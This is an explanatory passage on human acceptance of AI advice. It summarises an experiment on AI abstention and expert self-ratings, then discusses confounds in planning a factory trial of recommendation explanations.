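The detergent classifier always gave a recommendation, because even "no action" meant leaving the speed alone. A system that can abstain sometimes gives none, for instance when a sensor reading looks wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how abstaining affects people's response to later advice.

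The researchers analysed the decisions of 455 people recruited online. Each participant answered eight financial problems, such as choosing a credit card, before and after seeing the AI's response. Every problem had two good options and two or three bad ones. One group got advice on all eight problems. The other group was told beforehand that the AI would advise only when it judged its input to be beneficial. This group saw "No advice available" on two of the third to sixth problems, which the researchers had actually chosen at random. Both groups got advice on the last two problems, and it always favoured a good option that the participant had not picked. All the advice came with an explanation written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the explanations cannot account for a difference between the groups.

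The table gives the percentage of cases in which people switched to the recommended option on the last two problems:

| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as experts (115) | 38.2 | 53.3 |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4 | 68.1 |

Abstention made the self-rated experts more willing to accept later advice. The others became slightly less willing, which could be chance, but the difference between the effects on the two groups is statistically significant. The effect depended on how expert people believed they were, while their actual accuracy made no detectable difference to it.

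Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people tire of comparing each recommendation with their own opinion, and that they get a rest when the AI abstains. The self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.14 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). However, the researchers estimate that the lower effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance. The comparison is also complicated because, where one group got no advice, the other was advised to switch even if its first answer was already good, which may have been irritating. The researchers looked for signs that such disagreements had put people off and found none.

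Giving experienced operators fewer recommendations might therefore work better than giving them more explanation. The experiment lasted 15 minutes and involved no machine, so this is a guess worth testing in a factory.

### How these factors could distort a factory trial

The abstention experiment shows how an average can hide an effect. If the two kinds of people made up the same share of each group, overall acceptance was about 64.5 per cent with constant advice and 64.4 per cent with abstention. An average could also hide the effect of explanations on the detergent line if they made veterans less likely to follow the advice and newcomers more likely. The researchers would need to record each operator's experience and self-rated expertise before the trial and plan to analyse operators separately by these measures, although a single factory may have too few operators for a clear answer.

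Distrust and delays could also hide an effect. The trial outlined earlier needed about 95 wrong recommendations per version to detect a rise from 40 to 60 per cent in how often operators followed them. If operators open only 40 per cent of the messages, because the app is slow or they think the data are bad, the share of all wrong recommendations that they follow rises only from 16 to 24 per cent. Each version then needs about 390 wrong recommendations, and the trial takes four months instead of one. Counting only opened messages would help, provided that operators can't see the explanation before they open one. Over several weeks, though, the explanations may affect how often operators open messages.

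The measured effect of advice can also depend on how researchers distribute it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) examines trials in which people's decisions depend on how much exposure they have had to a prediction tool. Such trials can underestimate the tool's effect because of how researchers assign cases to people, even when the same cases get the tool's help. If an operator needs to see twenty explanations before they become useful, a trial that gives each operator only five will miss the benefit.

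Explanations could appear to help for reasons unrelated to their content. If a popular shift leader helps write the sentences and recommends them to colleagues, adherence may rise because of the shift leader. Surveillance could also raise adherence. If the screen shows the reasons for "Increase speed", an operator who rejects the advice can't claim not to have known them and may expect to have to justify the decision to a manager. The operator might then follow the advice as a precaution, even when it is wrong.

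A placebo text from the same shift leader, with the same logging, would reveal part of this, because adherence would rise with the placebo too. It would also help to hide individual decisions from managers and to tell operators this before the trial starts. Delays should be the same in all groups, so the software must not hold back a recommendation while a language model writes the explanation. Managers and operators would also have to agree on what counts as a good decision. Otherwise, an operator who deliberately keeps the line at a steady, slower speed would appear to have misunderstood the advice.
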